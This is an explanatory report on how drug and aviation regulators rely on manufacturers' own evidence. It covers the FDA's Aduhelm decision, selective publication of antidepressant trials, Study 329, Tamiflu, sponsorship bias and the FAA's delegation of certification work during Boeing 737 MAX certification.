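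That approval was an exception, but it lowered the standard for a later drug for the same disease. HHS OIG describes a reviewer who did not think the later drug's effect on dystrophin clearly met the standard, but felt bound by what the FDA had already accepted.

HHS OIG recommended that the FDA specify which applications must go to its accelerated approval council, an internal body that Congress created to keep such decisions consistent. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented on May 18, 2026. HHS OIG had also recommended that the FDA properly document its meetings with companies, and it closed that recommendation as implemented on the same day.

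### Aduhelm and the limits of full access

The FDA had the patient data for aducanumab, worked closely with its maker, Biogen, and ran its own analyses. The agency's senior staff still disagreed about what the evidence showed.

Biogen ran two trials of identical design to test whether the drug slowed cognitive decline. It stopped both early, after an interim analysis suggested that they would probably fail, but the final data showed that one of the two had succeeded. FDA staff worked with Biogen to find out why the results differed. The agency then carried out a new analysis and found that the drug reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

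HHS OIG found three positions inside the agency:

- The Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval. Its reviewer argued that the trials were designed to test cognition, that only the planned analysis was valid, and that nothing compelling linked the reduction in plaques to a benefit for patients.
- The clinical lead in the Office of Neuroscience and the Office of Clinical Pharmacology thought the successful trial, with other evidence, justified a traditional approval.
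- The director of the Office of Neuroscience and two more senior directors supported accelerated approval. They thought the effect on plaques was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and that patients could have the drug while another trial tested this.

These people had the same data but disagreed about how to treat a trial that succeeded when its twin failed. The statistician thought that explanations found after the event could not rescue the result. Others thought the failed trial had failed for reasons they could identify. They also disagreed about how much weight to give a marker and how much uncertainty to accept when patients have few alternatives. More data from the same trials would not have settled the last question, because it is about values as much as evidence.

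The advisory committee was less divided. Ten of its 11 members voted against treating the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. On whether Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on plaques, five voted yes and six were uncertain. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in June 2021 based on that effect, but it had never asked the committee whether the effect was enough for such an approval. Three committee members resigned in protest.

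The file makes it hard to judge how close the FDA and Biogen became while analysing the data together. According to HHS OIG, the file documents five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, whereas congressional investigators counted at least 40.

Later events did not clearly prove either side right. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody knows what it would have found. But in 2023 a confirmatory trial showed that lecanemab, which also removes amyloid plaques, benefited patients, and in 2024 the FDA gave traditional approval to a third such drug, donanemab. The directors' view of the marker therefore looks more reasonable than it did in 2021, though this does not show that aducanumab worked or that the evidence at the time was good enough.

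### Changes at the FDA since 2025

In spring 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA and said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. The reviewers and inspectors themselves may have kept their jobs, but they also need the staff who maintain their databases and arrange their trips. Outsiders would find the effect hard to measure, because skipping a check doesn't lead to a visible drug failure, at least for some years.

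A change in the evidence the FDA requires may matter more. The agency traditionally expected two successful main trials for a new drug, though it often made exceptions. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one such trial, supported by other evidence, would become the default. They argued that one well-designed trial with good supporting evidence can be enough, and that a second delays useful drugs and adds to their cost.

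An ineffective drug with a 5% chance of passing one trial has a 0.25% chance of passing two, provided the trials are statistically independent. If there is only one trial, supporting laboratory evidence can make up for some of the lost protection, but it is usually less direct than a second trial.

Two of the drugs that worried HHS OIG also show what a second trial can add. If Biogen had run only the successful trial of aducanumab, reviewers would have seen a positive result and nothing to contradict it. For HPC, the FDA's statistical reviewer remained unconvinced through two rounds of review because there was no second trial, and agreed to approval only on the understanding that one would follow. Eight years after approval, that second trial failed to confirm the benefit.

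### Why the EMA relies more on the company's analysis

European regulators inspect trial sites and question companies in detail, but they have seldom recalculated results from patient records. The EMA (2022) stated that it based its clinical assessment mainly on summaries and study reports, which the company writes. According to its page on the *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies submit data in aggregated form or as PDF listings of individual patients. An assessor could in principle find the 40 missing patients from the earlier example in a PDF, but would first have to extract them from hundreds of pages.

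The EMA can already ask a company for patient-level data in a usable electronic format, but it has not done so routinely, and some countries have lacked the staff. In 2022 it began a pilot in which companies volunteer their data. An interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value in having the data from the start, such as a better understanding of the application or fewer questions for the company, and 93% saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. They also reported that the European network was short of expertise in statistical programming and biostatistics.

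These are participants' opinions, and they do not show how often the patient data would have changed a decision. The sample is also small. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, lists the first ten applications, eight for new authorisations and two for changes to existing ones. The total had reached 13 by December 2025, according to the EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). The sample is also self-selected, because companies volunteer their data, and a company that suspects a reanalysis would undermine its results is unlikely to do so.

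HMA/EMA's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026), from the EMA and the heads of the national agencies, schedules a transition between 2026 and 2028 to systematic submission for medicines that go through the EU's central procedure. Psarelli expects more extensive statistical work only for some applications, such as complex ones or those where the company is not cooperating. The follow-up report on the pilot has been delayed from late 2026, in her timetable, to the second quarter of 2027, in the workplan.

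The change is tied to a wider reform of EU medicines law, which the European Parliament approved on November 25, 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*, the main acts still had to be signed and published after the vote, and would enter into force 20 days after publication. The EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028, during which member states will update their national laws.

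## How far do companies' accounts of their drug trials depart from the full record?

An FDA reviewer should have a report of every trial a company ran on its drug. Doctors, patients and investors mostly rely on journal articles and press releases, which the company has much more freedom to shape. Several research teams have compared these public accounts with fuller records, such as regulators' files, and found that the public accounts were usually more favourable, sometimes by a large margin.

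### What a sponsor stands to gain

A successful trial can be worth far more than it costs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million and cites an estimate that research and development can cost $2.6 billion per approved drug. According to Oostrom's online appendix, five antidepressants each earned more than $1 billion in the United States in 2006.

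Delay is expensive too. A patent keeps running while the drug waits for approval, although US law restores part of the lost time. If a drug would sell $1 billion a year, each lost month of protected sales costs the company about $83 million in revenue. Delay may also let a competitor reach doctors first. A company therefore has a strong motive to avoid a result that would make the FDA ask for another trial.

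Favourable results still help a company after its drug is approved, because sales representatives show published trials to doctors. Oostrom describes a trial that Merck ran to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. Merck's chief scientist counted the trial among the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

### Where bias enters

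Researchers who reviewed industry funding for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, think a sponsor can influence a study at almost every stage. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) gives their list, from how the sponsor frames the question to the "spin" it puts on the conclusions.

The company first decides what to compare its drug with. Beating a placebo is usually easier than beating the best existing treatment. Oostrom found that sponsors tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. The dose of the rival drug also matters, because too little will make it look less effective and too much will make its side effects look worse.

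The choice of patients can also decide the result. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial that found the herbal remedy St John's wort ineffective against major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's advocates didn't claim it worked for such people. The researchers who ran the trial had criticised earlier, more favourable studies for comparing the herb with too low a dose of an antidepressant. Both objections are reasonable, so it is hard to say which side's design was biased.

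After seeing the results, the company can change which measure it emphasises. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) identifies 11 journal articles about trials in which the drug had failed on its primary endpoint. Each article highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the primary one, and nine omitted the failed result.

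A company's account can also depart from the full record in how it analyses the data. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, describe two trials of desvenlafaxine that both failed. A single article pooled them and handled patients who had dropped out differently from the primary analysis. The pooled result was statistically significant and went into the abstract, while the two failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the primary method, they found a small effect that could easily have been due to chance.

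The simplest way for companies to depart from the full record is not to publish a trial. Companies ran seven trials of vilazodone, another antidepressant. Five failed, and only the two that succeeded appeared in journals.

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

To find out how much difference such choices make overall, Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article about each trial and, if they found none, asked the company whether one existed.

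The FDA's files make a good benchmark because companies must tell the agency about a trial, and how they will analyse it, before they know the result. The files cover the same trials that companies described to doctors, so differences between the two accounts can't be explained by companies testing better drugs than other researchers do. Both accounts also use the companies' own data, but the FDA received a much fuller one.

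The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in a journal. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of these were published that way, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive. Someone who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when by the FDA's count 51% had.

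The drugs also looked stronger in the journals, where their overall effect size was 0.41, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files. Effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. At an effect size of 0.31, the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on placebo, compared with about 66% at 0.41.

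Unpublished trials seem to have caused more of this exaggeration than misleading articles did. The FDA's own figures for the published trials alone give an effect size of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials added about 0.06, and the higher figures in the articles added another 0.04.

Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
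|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Share of trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The follow-up classifies one of the older trials differently, which is why it gives 11% and not three out of 36.)

Reporting improved, but half of the failed trials were still not reported as failures. All of the misreporting concerned desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. The two newest drugs had none, which is encouraging, but two drugs are too few to show that the industry has changed. The remaining exaggeration disappears if the analysis includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved.

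*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* combined 522 published and unpublished trials and still found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, mostly by a modest amount. Both of Turner's studies measured benefits, not harms. In separate work on the older drugs, his group found that reports of serious side effects were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

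### Press releases and rejection letters

When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For a long time, the company decided how much of this letter to disclose. In Europe, however, the EMA has to publish its reasons, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) notes.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 such letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate criticisms. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the press releases matched 93 of these, or 14%.

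That figure makes companies look worse than they were, because the average letter contained 11 criticisms, some about manufacturing details, and nobody would expect a short press release to list them all. But companies left out the serious criticisms almost as often as the rest, disclosing 16% of those about efficacy and 15% of those about safety. Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reports that the FDA asked for a new trial in 32 letters, and only 59% of the related press releases mentioned the request. It also reports that seven letters noted higher death rates among patients on the drug, and only one press release mentioned them.

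The researchers worked for the FDA, which had its own interest in the matter. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), a post by two lawyers on an industry law firm's blog, described the study as part of an FDA campaign to release the letters. Because the letters were secret, outsiders could not check how the researchers had matched the companies' statements to them. An FDA team that included two of the same researchers later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 letters in which the agency refused to begin a review. Companies disclosed 16% of the letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

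In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from its files. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish future letters promptly. The analysts interviewed in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think companies have since become more candid, because the letter can now contradict a misleading press release. One company, Disc Medicine, released its letter alongside its own announcement. Nobody seems to have measured the change yet.

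The FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters is on weak legal ground. Lurie said in 2015 that publishing them would probably require new regulations, according to The Rheumatologist, but the FDA started before changing its regulations. Its existing rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, 2026). The agency stopped publishing the letters in April 2026 after an unnamed company filed a petition, then released 14 more in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, 2026). By November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

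An FDA rejection letter gives the agency's view, which can be wrong. When the FDA published its letter to Capricor Therapeutics, the company accused the agency of misinterpreting the efficacy data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Readers are still better off with both the company's account and the FDA's.

### Study 329

Researchers rarely get to see patients' original records. An exception is Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents. The 2001 journal article implied that the drug was safe and effective for this age group.

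Documents from a lawsuit later showed that a medical communications company had ghostwritten the article. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the ghostwriter wrote every draft, with limited input from the named authors, and the company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved.

In 2015 an independent team published a reanalysis of the trial, which found that paroxetine had done no better than placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol. To look for harms, the team checked the original case report forms, which doctors fill in for each patient, but could examine them for only 34% of the patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* gives the example of events that the company had recorded as "mood lability" but the team judged to be suicidal behaviour or thoughts. Nobody could have discovered this from the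 original article or the company's summary tables.

The reanalysis also required judgement about which events counted as suicidal, and the researchers knew how controversial the trial had become. But their conclusion that the drug didn't work follows from the original protocol and depends much less on such judgement.

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, and in 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve US charges that included promoting paroxetine for children. GSK also had to post the results of all its trials online, which let Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) use the complete set of trials in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. The original article is still a problem for researchers. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to check how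 far older trials with unreliable data affected their estimates.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Roche's antiviral drug Tamiflu in case of a flu pandemic, and the UK alone spent more than £400 million. They did so partly because they believed the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. An early Cochrane review had supported this belief, but in 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, noticed that the review relied on Roche's pooled analysis of ten trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

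The Cochrane reviewers spent more than three years trying to get the data from Roche, with the help of a public campaign by the medical journal BMJ. In 2013, Roche gave them its full clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators.

The new review, published in 2014, covered 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and made nausea and vomiting more common. The reviewers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. They also distrusted the apparent reduction in pneumonia, because many of the trials had not confirmed the diagnosis. The FDA, which had much more of the data from the start, had already made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications.

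Researchers still disagreed once they had the full record. In 2015 another team, with a grant from Roche, analysed the patient data and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu who took the drug. The Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, an approach that is more useful to doctors who prescribe without a test. But a 2023 analysis that included later trials found no clear reduction in admissions even among people with confirmed flu, so the Cochrane reviewers' doubts about this benefit look justified.

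### Does the sponsor's money change the result?

These cases might be unusually bad. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, examined the effect of industry funding more broadly by combining 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often. For harms, the reviewers had only four papers, and the estimate was too imprecise to be of much use.

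Companies can reasonably reply that their trials are often well run. The Cochrane reviewers found that company trials did as well as others on most standard measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Companies may also get better results because they test better drugs. A company has good reason to drop a weak drug before paying for a large trial, while a university might test an old drug that no company would fund.

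Oostrom's study is designed to rule this out by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

The method also allows for differences in how well the comparison group did. When the manufacturer of paroxetine sponsored a trial against placebo, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on placebo. In other trials the figures were 25% and 23%. The sponsorship effect for this pair is:

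(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

Oostrom estimates from 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that sponsorship raised a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The effect was larger, relative to the average, when the comparison was limited to industry-funded trials paid for by different companies.

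The estimate could still reflect differences in when sponsored trials were run or what kind of patients they enrolled. Adjusting for a drug's age lowered it only to 0.14, and adjusting for dose, trial length and patients' characteristics barely changed it. Oostrom could not observe some possible differences, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients. Most of the evidence also comes from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

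Selective publication seems to explain most of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored drugs that did well were much more likely to reach a journal than sponsored drugs that did badly, whereas for unsponsored drugs the result mattered much less. In 2008, Turner and colleagues had left open whether companies failed to submit bad results or journals rejected them. The difference suggests that companies were mainly responsible, because rejection by journals should have produced the same pattern in unsponsored trials. Oostrom estimates that adding the missing trials would remove between 50% and 90% of the sponsorship effect, assuming they resemble the few unpublished trials that researchers have found.

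So the companies are right about the quality of individual trials, but their reply doesn't answer the main criticism. A quality checklist can't show that a well-run trial was one of seven and that five of the others failed.

### What registration has repaired

Trial registration was meant to solve this problem. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many trials and post the results.

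There are signs that registration worked. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, and probably smaller among registered trials too. Attitudes and other rules changed at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, examined the results that sponsors had posted on the registry. They found no cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance, which would be expected if companies had been adjusting their analyses until they got a positive result.

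Sponsors register many trials without reporting the results. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and had results for 23% of them. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials covered by the American law, and on time for 41%. Companies complied more often than universities did, which suggests that some results are missing through neglect as well as concealment. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2021 but had not done so.

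These compliance figures are at least five years old, and the rate may have risen. A registry lets readers see that a result is missing or that the main measure has changed, but even full compliance wouldn't stop a company from choosing a weak comparator or an unhelpful group of patients.

### Do doctors discount industry trials by the right amount?

Biased reporting may do less harm if doctors already allow for the sponsor's influence. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether they do. The researchers sent 269 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, and the researchers randomly varied whether it listed a drug company as the funder, listed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or left out funding altogether.

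The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug that had done well in a rigorous trial. They also trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it. The odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

Doctors marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trials were rigorous or weak, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, not its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Others welcomed the doctors' caution, as in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012).

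Later evidence makes the doctors' caution easier to defend. The Cochrane review found a bias that standard quality measures do not detect, and Oostrom traced most of the sponsorship effect to unpublished trials. A doctor who sees one excellent company trial still doesn't know how many others there were. Rigour should still raise the doctor's confidence somewhat, because an ineffective drug is less likely to pass a rigorous trial by luck, even if the company runs several.

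It is harder to say whether doctors discount sponsored trials by the right amount. Kesselheim and colleagues measured willingness to prescribe, which can't be converted into Oostrom's measure of how much sponsorship inflates a drug's effect. The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so they probably paid more attention to the sponsor than they would in a busy clinic. Oostrom calculates that doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs if they discounted sponsored trials properly, assuming that they make little allowance for sponsorship now.

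Discounting every drug's published results by the same amount is crude. Turner and colleagues found accurate reports of every trial of vortioxetine, one of the newer antidepressants, but of only two of the seven trials of vilazodone. A doctor who applied the same discount to both would underrate vortioxetine and overrate vilazodone. It would be better to look up the company's other trials of the drug in the registry and apply a large discount only if results are missing.

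## How does aviation certification rely on the manufacturer's own findings?

Unlike a drug company, an aircraft maker employs some of the people who judge its safety evidence on the regulator's behalf. Aviation's safety record suggests this arrangement can work well. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 showed that the FAA could approve a design without understanding one of its most dangerous features.

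### From application to certificate

In *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congressional Research Service analyst Elias (2021) describes three kinds of certificate. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes five to nine years. Amending the certificate of an existing type usually takes three to five years.

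The FAA and the manufacturer first settle which rules the design must meet. A new design must meet the latest rules, but a modified design can keep older ones for the parts that the changes don't affect. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its requirements were therefore a mixture of rules from 1967, from 2012, when Boeing applied, and from the years between, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or international aviation authorities. If no suitable rule exists for an unusual feature, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

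The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA decides which of these items to judge itself and which to delegate. Boeing and the FAA agreed on 93 plans for the MAX. The FAA initially kept 58 and delegated 35, but the split changed over the next five years.

Engineers also list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

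| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

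The classification can determine the design. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). A system that relies on this sensor alone just meets the limit for a major failure, but fails 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If the system instead compares two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, both would have to go wrong in the same hour to mislead it. The probability of that is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are statistically independent. The engineer therefore needs a second sensor if they rate the failure as hazardous, but not if they rate it as major.

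The manufacturer then runs most of the tests and analyses, and FAA pilots fly some of the tests. To finish the process, the manufacturer must show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does, a step called a finding of compliance. A separate FAA group, the Flight Standardization Board, decides what training pilots will need.

### Who makes the findings

The US government has relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. FAA engineers vetted each candidate and dealt with them directly. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company, which then manages the employees who make findings for the FAA.

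While doing this work, the employees are legally independent of their employer, and the FAA can reverse their decisions or withdraw the company's authority. But the employer still pays them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, about 1,500 Boeing engineers acted for the FAA, and the FAA office in Seattle had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee them, or one for every 60.

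The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any outsider and may be the only people with recent experience of a new technology. Delegating routine work also leaves the FAA's specialists more time for unfamiliar features. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency would need 10,000 more engineers and $1.8 billion to replace the delegates.

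Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer, disputes this figure in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*. He points out that the FAA certified the Boeing 757, 767 and 777 with a smaller Seattle office than it had later. But the FAA was already delegating work to individual engineers then, so his comparison supports that older kind of delegation but does not show that the FAA could manage without any.

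Defenders of the system also point to its results. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, says the fatality rate on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That decline would be hard to reconcile with a certification system that regularly approved dangerous aircraft. But better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The figures also leave out the two MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft, even though the FAA had certified the design.

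### How MCAS worked and how it grew

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so the aircraft would still handle like its predecessors.

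MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did so when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The original version of MCAS was for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. It could tilt the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. In March 2016, soon after test flights began, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty sensor could now set off a much more powerful system, including just after takeoff, when a crew has little height to recover.

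A pilot could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but the system would reset after five seconds and push the nose down again, repeating this for as long as the sensor showed a high angle. Pilots who recognised the problem could stop it for good by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser controls.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised what to do, and the crew landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the use of the cutout switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

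In March 2019, one sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read about 75 degrees while the other read a few degrees, which was normal for a climb. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault immediately. All 157 people on board died. The first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) listed for Boeing to fix were the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands.

### Why Boeing accepted a single sensor

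Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the activation within four seconds and correct it, so the later, more powerful version of MCAS did not seem much more dangerous than the first. According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020), the lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments.

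Boeing had reasons to doubt the assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. When it reassessed the failure in 2016, it found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. In an earlier simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken about that long and judged the result catastrophic. The rating therefore depended on whether a crew would need four seconds or ten to react while a faulty sensor was also setting off several other warnings.

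The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced one of Boeing's assumptions, that pilots would immediately act to relieve heavy forces on the controls, to the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer who checked Boeing's analysis against that guidance might have approved it without noticing, any more than Boeing had, that the assumption was flawed.

A separate Boeing analysis found that the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic, but Boeing judged the risk acceptable because it considered the failure extremely unlikely. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and did not send it to the FAA, which was not required to review it.

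### What the FAA knew

Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a minor addition to an existing system. It did not tell the FAA's certification engineers about the March 2016 changes. Courthouse News reports that some FAA flight-test staff knew about them, but the information didn't reach the certification engineers. In September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing.

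The FAA received Boeing's formal risk assessment only a few months before it approved the aircraft in March 2017, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. FAA managers said this was not unusual. The agency did not get a full explanation of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash.

FAA experts were supposed to concentrate on new or risky features, but they relied on Boeing to tell them which those were. As Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change. In Milgrom's theory, the FAA's engineers would have taken Boeing's silence as a warning, but they couldn't do so because they didn't know there was a change to disclose.

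The FAA also made a serious mistake with the information it had. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 crashes over its lifetime and cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the limit the agency considered acceptable. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, and it decided that these instructions would reduce the risk enough until July 2019, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed that March.

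### The cost of training pilots

Boeing wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. That training costs money and takes pilots off the schedule, so avoiding it was a strong selling point. According to Dostert, Boeing would have owed a $280 million penalty on its Southwest Airlines contract alone if the MAX had required simulator training.

This gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, obtained by House investigators, recorded a concern that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. Boeing later asked the FAA if it could remove MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, and the FAA agreed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, as a result, the Flight Standardization Board was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

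At least some of this was more than an oversight. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the board about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022, but the verdict did not undo Boeing's admission.

Boeing was also slow to report a faulty cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on many aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the two congressmen who led the House inquiry, wrote that Boeing did not disclose the problem until after the Lion Air crash. The rules had not required the alert, but once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to make sure it worked.

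### Was delegation to blame?

Investigators mostly agreed about the facts but not about how far delegation had caused the failure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was the harshest report. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had become too close to the company. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews, and less partisan reviews confirmed much of what they found.

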